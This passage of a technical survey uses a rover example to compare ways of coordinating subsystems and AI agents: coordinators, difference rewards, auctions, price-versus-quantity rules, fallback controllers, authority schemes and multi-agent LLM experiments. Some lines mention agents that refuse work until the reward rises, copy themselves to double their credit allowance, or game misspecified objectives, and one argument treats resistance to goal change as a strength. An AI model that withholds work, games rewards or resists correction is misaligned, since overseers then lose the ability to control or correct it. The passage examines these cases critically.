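A supervisor can discourage an instrument from overstating its needs by charging it for the power it requests. The instrument still decides what to ask for, but the charge changes which requests are worth making. The parcel company influences its drivers' choices in the same way when it pays a bonus per parcel instead of telling each driver which street to take first.

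### Coordinating the levels below

In *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems*, Mesarović, Macko and colleagues (1970) developed a general theory of control systems with several levels. They had set out its two main principles in a paper in the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969). In their simplest case, a coordinator sits above several lower units, and only the lower units act on the process. Each lower unit solves its own problem, which leaves out its effects on the others. The coordinator adjusts these problems until the lower units' solutions also solve the problem of the whole system. The coordinator's task has to be simpler than that overall problem, because otherwise it could just as easily solve the overall problem itself and tell the lower units what to do.

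Under the interaction prediction principle, the coordinator gives each unit a prediction of how the others will affect it. Each unit picks its best action assuming the prediction is right. The coordinator then compares its predictions with what happens and corrects them. The system should reach its overall optimum once the predictions are right.

Under the interaction balance principle, the coordinator changes the units' goals instead. Each unit then chooses its action and reports which inputs from the other units would best meet its goal. The coordinator compares these with the inputs the units would actually get, and changes the goals again until the two match.

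Suppose waste heat from the rover's motors warms its electronics. The driving subsystem's cost of giving off y units of heat is (y − 2)², which is lowest at 2 units. The heater's cost of receiving u units is (u − 6)², which is lowest at 6. The coordinator makes the heater pay the driving subsystem for each unit, and it can find the right price without seeing either cost formula. At a price of 2, the driving subsystem offers 3 units and the heater requests 5, so the coordinator raises the price. At a price of 4, both choose 4 units. The total cost, excluding the payment, is then 4 + 4 = 8, the lowest possible.

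Prediction does not work in this example. The coordinator can correctly tell the heater to expect 2 units from driving, but the total cost is 16 because driving's goal leaves out the heater's cost. According to the 1969 paper, a designer therefore needs proof that a match guarantees the overall optimum before relying on either principle. For interaction balance, a match guarantees the optimum if the overall cost is the sum of the units' costs and the changes to their goals cancel out once supply meets demand, as the heater's payment and driving's income do. Ensuring that some price produces a match requires further conditions on the cost functions.

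In another paper in the same volume, by Kulikowski, the upper controller announces quantities and observes something like prices, rather than the other way round. It assigns each lower controller a quantity of a resource, and the lower controller reports how much a little more would be worth to it. The upper controller then shifts the resource towards the units that report the highest values.

### Rewarding each subsystem for its contribution

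Engineers who can choose the subsystems' objectives can try to build in coordination from the start. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* studies systems of many learning agents in which each agent has a private utility and a "world utility", G, measures how well the whole system performs. The designer must choose private utilities so that agents pursuing them also raise G.

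A private utility should be aligned with G and learnable. It is aligned, or "factored" in Tumer and Wolpert's term, if whenever one agent changes its action and the others don't, that agent's private utility rises exactly when G rises. It is learnable if it depends mainly on the agent's own actions, so that the agent can tell what those actions achieve.

Paying every agent G itself gives perfect alignment, but it is hard to learn from in a large group. An agent among a thousand might do something useful and see G fall because of what the other 999 did. The difference reward is easier to learn from. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as

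Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z describes what all the agents do and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution. The term G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what agent i does, so subtracting it never changes which of agent i's actions scores best. It does remove much of the variation that comes from the other agents.

Suppose three instruments on the rover observe targets X, X and Y, and G counts the distinct targets.

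| | Target | G | G without this instrument | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument 1 | X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Instrument 2 | X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Instrument 3 | Y | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the supervisor gave each instrument a reward of 1 for observing any target, the two on X would gain no reward by moving. Under the difference reward, either one can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by turning to a new target, Z, which also raises G from 2 to 3.

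Tumer and Wolpert tested such rewards on measuring devices, each with a fixed error. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the aim was to bring the average error of the included devices close to zero. With 100 agents, those that received G had difficulty learning, and the best results came from a reward that compares an agent's action with its average action. With 1,000 agents, those given this reward did up to twenty times better than a simple search. Agents given a simpler version, which compares the agent's action with one fixed action and is closer to Dᵢ, did not make the same use of the extra devices.

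Each X observer has a zero in the table because it is redundant, but only as long as the other stays. If the supervisor switched off both because each earned nothing, G would fall to 1. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that a single number per agent cannot account for interaction, and defines an agent's contribution in terms of which others are present.

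Alignment also covers only changes that one agent makes alone. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a multi-rover test problem in which a target may count only if several rovers observe it together. Suppose a target W is worth 5 but needs two instruments at once. The two X observers would each earn 5 if both turned to W, but if only one turns, its reward stays at 0, so neither gains by going first.

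Researchers now apply the same idea to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a team's result with the result after removing one agent. In a pair where a "Thinker" advises a "Solver", the Solver also answers without advice for comparison. An agent that contributes nothing gets no reward from its partner's success. But *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent also changes what every later agent reads, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence, not of the particular message it sent. For an emergent function such as the robots' crumb trail, the supervisor might be unable to work out G(z₋ᵢ) without running the system again with one robot fewer.

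### Making honesty pay

Difference rewards assume that the supervisor can calculate G. If G depends on how much each subsystem needs a slot, the supervisor has to ask the subsystems, and each one has a reason to exaggerate, just as it has when it states its maximum claim for the Banker's algorithm.

Suppose one open slot is worth 9 credits to the instrument, 6 to driving and 4 to the heater. If the supervisor gives the slot to whichever subsystem reports the highest value, each should report the largest number it can. If the winner pays its own bid, the instrument should bid less than 9, but how much less depends on what it expects the others to bid.

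In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the instrument values a slot at 9 and driving values it at 6. If every subsystem bids its true value, the instrument wins, pays 6 and gains 3. The instrument would still pay 6 if it bid 20, and it would lose the slot and the gain if it bid 5. If driving bid 10, it would win but pay 9 for a slot it values at 6. A subsystem's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so no subsystem can do better than to bid its true value, whatever the others bid.

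The auction is closely related to the difference reward. Let G be the value of the slot to the subsystem that gets it. G is 9 with the instrument present. Without the instrument, driving would get the slot and G would be 6. The instrument's difference reward is therefore 3, the same as its gain in the auction, and the other two subsystems' rewards are 0. The supervisor charges the winner the value the others lose because of its presence, so each subsystem's gain equals its contribution to G. The supervisor does not need to know the values in advance to do this.

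Bidding in credits shifts the problem of incomparable utilities to the supply of credits, because a subsystem with a large allowance can outbid one whose task matters more to the mission. If unspent credits carry over to the next day, bidding truthfully can also stop being the best strategy. The driving subsystem might bid 8 for a slot it values at 6, so that the instrument wins but has two fewer credits the next day.

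### What no payment scheme can achieve

If the supervisor returns the instrument's six credits in equal shares, each subsystem gets 2. This refund removes the incentive to bid honestly, because driving can bid 8, still lose, and push the price up to 8, which raises its share to about 2.67.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If participants can value the options in any way, no scheme can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honest reporting each participant's best strategy whatever the others report, and have the payments add up to zero. This is serious for people sharing the cost of a bridge, because the surplus is real money that they lose. It matters less on a rover, where the supervisor can cancel the six credits and issue new ones on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the bids.

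A different problem arises when one subsystem already holds a resource that another could use. Suppose the heater has the last slot and can sell it to the driving subsystem. Each has information only about its own value for the slot, which could be anything from 0 to 10 credits. If the slot is worth 4 to the heater and 9 to driving, they should trade. One way to ensure that neither gains by misreporting its value is to charge driving the heater's reported value, 4, and pay the heater driving's reported value, 9. The supervisor then has to supply the missing 5 credits.

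Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no scheme avoids this problem. When the two ranges of values overlap, no scheme can simultaneously produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, leave both sides willing to take part, and run without outside money. This holds even if honesty only has to be each side's best policy on average, assuming the other side is honest. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the best scheme without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 2.5 higher than the seller's. If the slot were worth 6 to driving and 4 to the heater, driving could not buy it, even though the trade would create value.

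A supervisor has two options that a marketplace lacks. It can pay the subsidy in credits it issues itself, or it can make participation compulsory. If participation is compulsory, other schemes can achieve efficient trade without a subsidy, provided everyone knows how likely each value is. The parcel company has less freedom, because its subsidies cost money and its drivers can resign.

### Prices or quantities

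Often a supervisor wants to influence how much of something a subsystem does and doesn't know what the work costs the subsystem. It can order a fixed quantity, or it can offer a price per unit and let the subsystem decide. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these options in 1974. His formula for the expected advantage of the price is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here B is the benefit of the work to the mission and C is its cost to the subsystem. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as the quantity grows, and it is normally negative. C″ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises. σ² is the variance of the error in the supervisor's estimate of the cost of one more unit. A positive Δ means the supervisor should set a price.

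When σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, a B″ of −1 gives Δ = 4 × 1 / 8 = 0.5, so the price is better. A B″ of −3 gives Δ = 4 × (−1) / 8 = −0.5, so the order is better by the same amount.

Suppose the supervisor wants measurements from the instrument, and each unit of measurement will cost either 2 more or 2 less than the supervisor expects. If the supervisor orders a planned amount, the instrument delivers it in both cases. If the supervisor sets the best price instead, the instrument delivers one unit more when the cost is low and one unit less when it is high, which saves 1 in costs on average. But the mission benefits more from a steady amount, and the variation reduces its average benefit by half the size of B″, which is 0.5 in the case where the price works better and 1.5 in the case where the order works better.

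An order suits keeping the rover warm at night, because falling a few degrees short could destroy the electronics, while a few extra degrees are worth little. For driving on an ordinary afternoon, a price is more suitable, because each extra kilometre is worth about as much as the last. If the supervisor knew the subsystem's costs exactly, σ² would be zero and either method would work equally well.

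Weitzman's formula assumes that the curves have simple shapes near the planned quantity, that the subsystem responds to the price, and that the supervisor sets a price or an order once without revising it. The choice between a price and an order matters less when the supervisor can revise either one every few minutes.

### Learning the prices

To set a useful price, the supervisor has to know how the subsystem will respond. In *Coordination and Communication of Autonomous Subsystems in Cyber Physical Systems*, a coordinator steers the subsystems by adding rewards to their utilities. It knows each subsystem's target state but not how heavily the subsystem weighs departures from that target against the effort of acting. The paper proposes that the coordinator observe the subsystems to learn how they respond.

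The rover's heater shows how this could work. Its utility was −(T − 10)² − 4p², where p is the number of slots it took and T is the temperature, which started at −10 °C and rose by five degrees per slot. Suppose the coordinator knows everything about this formula except its two weights, 1 on the temperature term and 4 on the slot term. Suppose also that the heater can use fractions of a slot. The heater takes three slots at a price of 26 per slot and two at a price of 84. Only the weights 1 and 4 fit both observations, so the coordinator can work out the price that would lead the heater to take any other number of slots.

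If the utilities are quadratic like the heater's, the coordinator must learn 2Nd² numbers for N subsystems with d state variables and d controls each, or 24 numbers for three subsystems with two of each. When the form of the utilities is unknown, the coordinator can instead announce rewards, let the subsystems indicate how they would respond, and adjust the rewards until the responses settle, before any subsystem acts. The paper proves that this process reaches the best result if the subsystems affect one another only weakly and their utilities are close to quadratic. The process may never settle if all the subsystems make large adjustments at once, so the paper also describes versions that penalise big changes.

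When conditions change too fast for such rounds of polling, the coordinator has to reuse older observations and assume that the weights have stayed the same. It also assumes that each subsystem looks only one step ahead, which seems the weaker assumption. A subsystem that planned further ahead could, without losing anything, give a false response during polling to get a better price when it acted. If the heating element wore down, the heater would respond differently to the same price, and the coordinator might mistake this for a change in the heater's weights.

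### Markets among AI agents

Most teams of AI agents rely on a central agent that divides up the work. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central agent with a market. Each agent buys the unfinished task from the previous agent, works on it, and sells it to the next. The agent that finishes the task collects the final reward.

Suppose a correct answer pays 10, and the last agent spends 2 to produce it. The unfinished task is then worth 8 to that agent. A rival that could finish it at a cost of 3 would pay up to 7, so the agent has to bid a little over 7, and this money rewards whoever prepared the task. Without a rival, the agent could bid almost nothing, and the agents before it could not cover their costs. Gemp and colleagues found that markets without competition collapsed in this way. Too much competition is also a problem.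 An earlier proof that such auctions lead to the best overall result assumed that every agent had an exact copy, but two copies would bid the full 8 against each other and earn nothing.

Their markets with similar but unequal agents stayed profitable and, they report, solved more tasks than centralised alternatives. They mainly used auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. In the second-price version, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so the platform must cover the difference, much as the supervisor did when the heater sold its slot.

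An honest bid is useful only if the bidder can estimate its own value accurately. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models, most released in late 2025, to predict their success on 93 programming tasks. On average, Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted a 92.9% chance of success and GPT-5.2 predicted 63.2%, but both solved 80.6% of the tasks. The models' median estimate of how much text they would have to process was about 2% of the true amount.

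Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated a bid for each model from its own forecasts. A model got the job if its bid was below a randomly drawn price of up to $1, and a failure cost it $2. At its forecast 63.2% chance of success, GPT-5.2 would need about $1.16 to cover the risk of failing, so it won only 5.4% of the auctions. At its true success rate, it would have needed about $0.48. It earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for a bidder that knew which tasks it could solve. Telling the models about their past results improved their forecasts but not their average profit. Newer models may judge themselves better, but the auction rules only remove the incentive to lie and do not correct mistaken forecasts.

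Other proposals deal with the rules of the marketplace. *Agent Exchange* (2025) would hold auctions when there are enough bidders and assign tasks directly when there are not, which might prevent the collapse that Gemp and colleagues describe. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market where AI agents hire one another, the reward for an unwanted task rises until an agent accepts it. This helps fill unpopular jobs, but it could also teach agents to refuse work until the reward rises. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) points out that if every new agent receives a starting allowance of credits, an agent can double its budget by copying itself.

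*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests "mission economies", in which markets direct many agents towards a shared social goal. It also warns that agents may trade too quickly for people to intervene, as automated traders did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. It recommends partly separating such markets from the human economy, for example with a special currency.

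### Subsystems that ignore payments

A price works only on a subsystem whose objective includes payments. The heater's formula contains temperature and power but no credits, so the heater would request three slots at any price. The earlier calculations with prices of 26 and 84 assumed that its designer had added a term for payments. A designer who can do that could add a term for the ridge instead, and might not need prices. Difference rewards also steer an instrument only if it learns from them. Once the rover's driving module has learned to maximise wheel turns and its training has ended, a bonus for reaching the ridge does not change how it drives.

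Credits can still influence a subsystem that doesn't value them in themselves if it can use them to buy something it needs. An instrument that must pay for tomorrow's slots has a reason to save credits today. But it has to plan far enough ahead to connect saving now with getting slots later, and a subsystem that can plan ahead can also learn to bid 8 credits for a slot worth 6 to drain a rival's account.

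Gemp and colleagues' practical solution was to attach a small bidding program to each agent. They trained only the bidding programs to seek profit and left the language models unchanged. A rover's engineers could similarly give the heater a bidder that buys power slots for it, bidding according to the value of warmth. The heater's access to power would then depend on prices, but its own objective would stay the same. Prices would have no effect if the heater could take power without going through its bidder.

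### Stating the goal

With rewards and prices, the supervisor must also specify what it wants. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) assumes that G, the objective for the whole system, is given: "We are always provided a G". If the rover's G is wrongly set to count distinct targets, its three instruments can get the maximum score by observing three different pebbles beside the wheels. The difference reward is perfectly aligned with this G, so the faster the instruments learn, the sooner they will ignore the ridge. Weitzman's formula likewise requires the mission's benefit curve, or at least its slope.

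In an auction, the supervisor only has to compare bids, but the slot goes to whichever subsystem values it most, and none of them values reaching the ridge. The supervisor can correct for this by bidding on the mission's behalf. On an evening when the slot would get the rover to the ridge, it could add 5 credits to driving's bid of 6, and driving would win with 11 against the instrument's 9. Driving would then pay 9 − 5 = 4 credits, and it would still do best by bidding what the slot is worth to it.

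To choose that figure, the supervisor has to know what the ridge is worth compared with a measurement, but it doesn't need a complete formula for G. In this case any bonus above 3 gives the same result, so a rough judgement is enough. The judgement has to be more exact when the bids are closer together, or when the rover has to weigh the ridge against its chance of surviving the night, and the supervisor can't get it from the subsystems' bids.

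## Limits, separation and the placing of authority

A supervisor that only has to keep the rover from freezing can set a limit and let the subsystems pursue their own objectives within it. Unlike a supervisor that directs the subsystems, it does not need to know what the ridge is worth compared with a measurement. But a limit based on a wrong assumption can still stall the mission or lose the rover.

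### Quotas and forbidden states

A quota is the simplest limit. Suppose the supervisor assigns four power slots to driving, three to the instrument and three to the heater. Setting these quotas requires knowing the total supply and roughly what each subsystem needs, but not the subsystems' objectives. Because the quotas are fixed, no subsystem gains by exaggerating a request.

Quotas fail when a task needs more slots than its subsystem is allowed. A driving task that needs eight slots would stall with a quota of four, even if the other six were idle. Raising driving's quota to eight would leave only two for the instrument and the heater together. The heater's three slots are enough when its element is new, but it might need five when the element is badly worn.

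Forbidden states are another kind of limit. If a supervisor enforces them by disabling events, it can miss an event that the designer never listed, such as the rover moving by running its wheel-cleaning routine. A supervisor that monitors the rover's position and can cut power to the wheels doesn't have to identify the event that moved it.

### The simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s for control software that is too complex to verify. The complex controller normally runs the plant, while a much simpler one that engineers can verify stands by. Switching logic monitors the plant and transfers control to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

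Suppose the rover's electronics fail below −20 °C and cool by at most 6 degrees an hour without heating. In an emergency, the simple controller gives the heater the next free slots, but it may have to wait up to two hours for a running task to release them. The electronics could cool by 12 degrees in that time, so the simple controller must take over by the time they reach −8 °C.

This calculation doesn't involve any subsystem's objective, so it holds even if the driving module is unreadable or works against the mission, as long as the module cannot change the failure temperature, the cooling rate or the waiting time. But an instrument that keeps adding measurements to its task can extend the wait, and after three hours the electronics could be at −26 °C. Reserving slots for the heater would remove the wait, though those slots would be idle for most of the day.

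Having the simple controller take over earlier also adds safety, but it stops useful work on evenings when nothing would have gone wrong. The simple controller only keeps the rover safe. If the complex software often brings the rover close to the limit, the simple controller could be running most of the time, and the rover might never survey the ridge.

### Near-decomposability

A supervisor also needs to know less if the subsystems barely affect one another. In 1962, Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer period they affect one another mainly through totals or averages.

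Simon's example was heat moving through a building with well-insulated rooms. Suppose the rover has two equal boxes with two compartments each. A temperature difference between compartments in the same box halves every five minutes, while a difference between the boxes' averages halves every ten hours. One box's compartments start at 14 °C and 6 °C, and the other's at 2 °C and −6 °C. After half an hour, the difference within each box has fallen from 8 degrees to about 0.1, but the boxes' averages are still close to 10 °C and −2 °C. After ten hours, if no heat escapes, the averages are 7 °C and 1 °C.

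A controller in one box can therefore ignore the other box for the next half hour. A supervisor planning the whole night must consider both boxes, but it needs only the two averages. Diaconescu and colleagues point to an earlier hierarchical design that also partly isolates its subsystems and runs successive levels at different speeds.

The supervisor still has to know which interactions are weak and how long they stay negligible. Competition for the rover's power isn't a weak interaction, because a slot that goes to the wheels is immediately unavailable to the heater. Quotas would restore some separation by reserving part of the supply for each subsystem. The design also fails if the subsystems find a new connection, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they began using a message board.

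### Watching the whole

Separating subsystems and limiting each one may not prevent a failure of the whole system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

The observer/controller architecture of Organic Computing adds supervision to a system that otherwise runs itself. The observer collects measurements, condenses them into a few system-level indicators, and may predict how they will change. The controller leaves the parts alone while the indicators stay within a range set by a user. When they leave that range, it can change the parts' rules, the connections between the parts, or their surroundings. It can also record which changes worked. The rest of the system keeps running if the observer and controller fail.

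Suppose the vehicle in Steels's foraging mission should receive at least ten rock samples an hour but receives only four. The trail may have broken up, or the rocks may have run out. Having each robot drop an extra crumb might help in the first case, but in the second it could keep drawing robots to an empty site. The observer can't tell these cases apart from the count alone, so it also has to check whether robots near the site still sense any samples.

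If a change takes an hour to affect the count and the controller acts every ten minutes, it will make six changes before the first has any effect. Work on small models suggests that central feedback is usually more efficient than letting the parts regulate themselves, but is more likely to become unstable when the system is large, decentralised or heavily disturbed.

The supervisor in this design can work without a full model of the parts as long as it has indicators that cover everything important, a sensible range for each, and at least one intervention that returns the system to those ranges in time. A supervisor that tracked only the business value of the AI consultancies' proposals, for example, would have had no reason to intervene as their ethics scores fell.

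### Three ways to assign authority

Diaconescu and colleagues define authority as the priority one level of a system has over another when the two conflict. It may be a right to veto or override the other level's decision, or to set the constraints within which that level decides. They describe three schemes.

Under top-down authority, the higher level makes the final decision, though it may take input from the lower levels first. This helps coordinate the parts, but if a decision is unworkable for several of them, the whole system may fail.

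Under bottom-up authority, the higher level only publishes information or recommendations. For example, every device connected to an electricity grid can measure the grid's frequency and adjust its own power use. The higher level needs to know much less about each device, but it cannot make the devices coordinate if their objectives favor doing something else.

In iterative authority, which Diaconescu and colleagues call "yoyo", the levels pass proposals and objections back and forth until they reach a decision. The higher level can ask for details only when they bear on a proposal. The exchange takes time, and someone still has to decide what happens if the levels never agree.

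One example is software that rearranges itself across the machines in a data centre. A controller moves a component to another machine, gives that machine time to find a good arrangement, and measures the effect on its own performance. It then keeps the move or tries something else. The scheme is top-down because results from the lower level inform the controller's decision but do not determine it.

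Diaconescu and colleagues explain that the scheme may break down when several controllers share machines but can't detect one another. In an invented example, two controllers each have a job that takes 100 milliseconds per request. A spare machine could do either job in 60 milliseconds, but would take 150 if it ran both. Both controllers move their jobs there, detect that requests have slowed, and move them back. The spare machine is then empty again, so the jobs may keep moving back and forth.

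One remedy is a "soft no", in which the spare machine warns a controller that another job is arriving and that requests will take 150 milliseconds. The controller can use or ignore the warning. But if the machine warns both controllers and both withdraw, it stays empty.

With a "hard no", the machine can accept the first job and refuse the second. Requests then take 60 milliseconds for one job and 100 for the other, and the movement stops. Neither controller needs any information about the other. But the machine could misuse this power by falsely reporting that it is full. Diaconescu and colleagues suggest that the machines might share information to find one that will accept the work. The rover's subsystems already have a kind of hard no, since the supervisor cannot take back a slot while a task is running.

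One iterative scheme schedules household electricity use. A software agent in each home generates several plans for running the appliances. The agents are arranged in a tree, and each chooses a plan after receiving the combined choices of the agents below it. The total then passes back down the tree, and the process repeats. Each household can set how much weight its agent gives to comfort, and a power company can pay the household to accept more inconvenience.

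An agent's position in the tree still gives it some influence. Suppose a factory needs 10 units of power in either the morning or the evening, and two homes need 1 unit each. If the homes choose first, one takes the morning and the other takes the evening. The factory then raises one period to 11 units. If the factory had chosen first, both homes could have avoided its period, and the peak would have been 10. A second round of choices could lower the peak to 10 in this small example, but Diaconescu and colleagues warn that a large consumer at the top can cause large swings in the total.

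Separately designed systems may also disagree about which level has priority, much as the two crews did at Überlingen.

### Ostrom's principles

Authority over different decisions can be placed at different levels. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight design principles in institutions that had successfully managed shared resources. As Diaconescu and colleagues use them, the first six concern the design of a single institution, and the last two how institutions can fit together. The seventh gives each community the right to organise itself without complete control from above. The eighth places smaller institutions inside larger ones.

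The seventh principle does not specify how much a higher authority may interfere. The authority could limit what a community decides, but tight enough limits would make the right to self-organise meaningless. If it only gave advice, communities might fail to deal with shared problems such as pollution. Diaconescu and colleagues think an iterative process between the two levels may work best.

In one electricity example, a government sets technical standards such as voltage and frequency, while local communities set their own prices. The government becomes involved in pricing only when power passes between a local grid and the national one. It can therefore leave most local details to the communities, but it has to know which local decisions affect people outside the community.

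The rover's supervisor could similarly give driving and the instrument seven slots to divide by agreement. It would then need to check only that the heater's three slots were safe and that seven were enough for the work. If the two subsystems agreed on a division that met both their objectives but never took the rover to the ridge, the supervisor would have no authority to change it.

### Goals that restrain one another

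Subsystems with conflicting objectives might also keep one another in check without anyone setting limits. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, makes a case for building conflict into autonomous systems on purpose, based on research into how people regulate their behaviour. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous system can have several independent goals, some of which conflict.
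2. It can pursue only one at a time, so it needs a process that selects one goal and suppresses the others.
3. This process switches goals when the current one is satisfied or blocked, when a more important one calls for attention, or when suppressing the others has gone on for too long.
4. Switching stops the system from pursuing one goal to excess, and a badly specified goal does less harm when it is only one of many.
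5. Such a system is therefore more stable and reliable than one with a single goal.

The premises about selecting and switching goals plausibly describe people, and engineers could build something similar. Suppose the rover's learned driving module is spinning the wheels in sand because its score counts wheel turns. A rule that lets other subsystems take over after an hour would limit the waste to an hour's power.

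The fourth premise is weaker. An hour's limit would not help if a few minutes of driving could take the rover over a cliff. Having many goals would not help either if they shared the same mistake. If all the subsystems had learned to score activity rather than results, the rover would switch from one useless activity to another. The process that switches goals also needs to recognise when a goal is blocked and which alternative is more urgent, so it needs some of the knowledge a supervisor might lack.

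Muraven acknowledges that conflict can waste resources. Progress on one goal may undo progress on another, so the system appears balanced while it uses energy without achieving anything. A heater and a cooler with different target temperatures could work against each other in this way. He also accepts that a system with many goals may be more easily distracted and give up too soon.

Correcting such a system may be even harder. Muraven expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause a catastrophic failure, because the system's behaviour depends on how all its goals interact. He counts this resistance to change as a strength, but it is a serious drawback for a supervisor that discovers a bad goal after training. Removing one competitor can also release another, as when some gut bacteria multiply after a course of antibiotics.

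Muraven also argues that a system would be aligned with people if its goals started from human ones. But the human motives he lists include dominance and gaining control, as well as helping others. He provides no experiment comparing artificial systems that have one goal with those that have several, which would make his case stronger.

### Central and decentralised teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents give some evidence about whether a central coordinator improves results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the task among the agents and checked their work, while in decentralised teams the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Each team had about the same computing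 budget as a single agent.

The table shows the single agents' average success rate on five of the six benchmarks, and how much higher or lower the teams' rates were in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
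| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

The kind of task mattered much more than the kind of coordination. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, then combine their findings. The planning task was to craft objects in Minecraft, and a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. Across all six benchmarks, success averaged 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for centralised teams and 47.7% for decentralised teams. The centralised teams took almost four times as many turns as the single agents.

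Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical support weakens when they account for having data from only six benchmarks. The threshold also can't be the whole explanation. On a benchmark of command-line work, single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time, which is below the threshold and almost the same as in financial analysis, but centralised teams did 19.2% worse than single agents.

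They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold in centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many tasks failed, so they are weaker evidence for a supervisor than they first appear. The teams' reported task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

On the web research task, centralised teams with a weak model as orchestrator and strong models as workers did better than teams with the reverse arrangement, in all three model families. For this task at least, capable subsystems seem to have mattered more than a capable supervisor.

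*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 kinds of failure, which six experts identified by examining 150 records of agents at work. An AI model then used the list, known as MAST, to label 1,642 records from seven software frameworks. Problems with the system's design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, problems between agents for 32.3%, and poor checking of results for 23.5%. The model's labels agreed fairly well with human ones, but these percentages are estimates, and most of the records come from models that were old by 2026.

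In one record, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had access to instructions showing that the username should be a phone number, but it did not pass this on, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login kept failing. A more powerful supervisor would have made no difference, because the supervisor lacked a fact that was available to its subsystem.

In a simulated software company, an agent playing the chief product officer could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, the task success rate rose by 9.4%. This result supports having a clear rule about who decides, but it comes from a single framework and does not show that the top agent should decide everything.

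Other studies favour less central control. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of coordinating agents, from a central coordinator to full autonomy. Among strong models, the choice of method changed quality by 44%, and the choice of model by about 14%. Quality showed no statistically significant loss as groups grew from 4 to 256 agents. Some agents chose not to take part, and the groups formed shallow hierarchies of their own. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, expect that in teams of more than three or four, communication will leave each agent too little capacity for its own work. Their fixed computing budget may explain some of the difference.

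Agents can also learn when to take the lead. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents bid for the right to take the next action while making an iron pickaxe. They averaged a reward of 41.5 over 32 runs, compared with 25.4 for the best alternative coordination method. The comparison may favour bidding, because the agents had trained to bid, while the alternatives were applied only at run time.

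Removing the supervisor doesn't guarantee that agents will correct one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecast in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models can make this worse, because their persuasive explanations lead other agents to defer. Decentralised teams therefore need a way to protect disagreement, just as centralised teams need a way for facts to reach the supervisor.

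These experiments mostly test how to coordinate agents that share a task. In *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a seminar report edited by Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu, a working group classifies systems of adapting agents by how selfish the agents are, how many are free of outside control, and how much they can observe of one another. Kim and colleagues varied control and communication but not selfishness, so their results may not carry over to a rover whose heater has an objective unrelated to the ridge.

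Failures may also take different forms when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When agents instead have private information and answer to different users, one agent may never discover what another can do. An action that is loyal to one user can also fail another. A rule about who makes the final decision would settle such a conflict, but it would not show whose interests should prevail.

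### The alignment control stack

Most real systems would combine several of these designs, and one control may interfere with another. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes an "alignment control stack" to organise the controls for AI. Its ten layers run from physical hardware at the bottom, through software, training and a model's behaviour, to groups of AI systems and public regulation at the top. Engineers would specify what they can measure and change at each layer. Each layer's behaviour would have certain guaranteed limits, so that the layer above could control it as a predictable system.

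Perrier illustrates the connection between two layers with a simple model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

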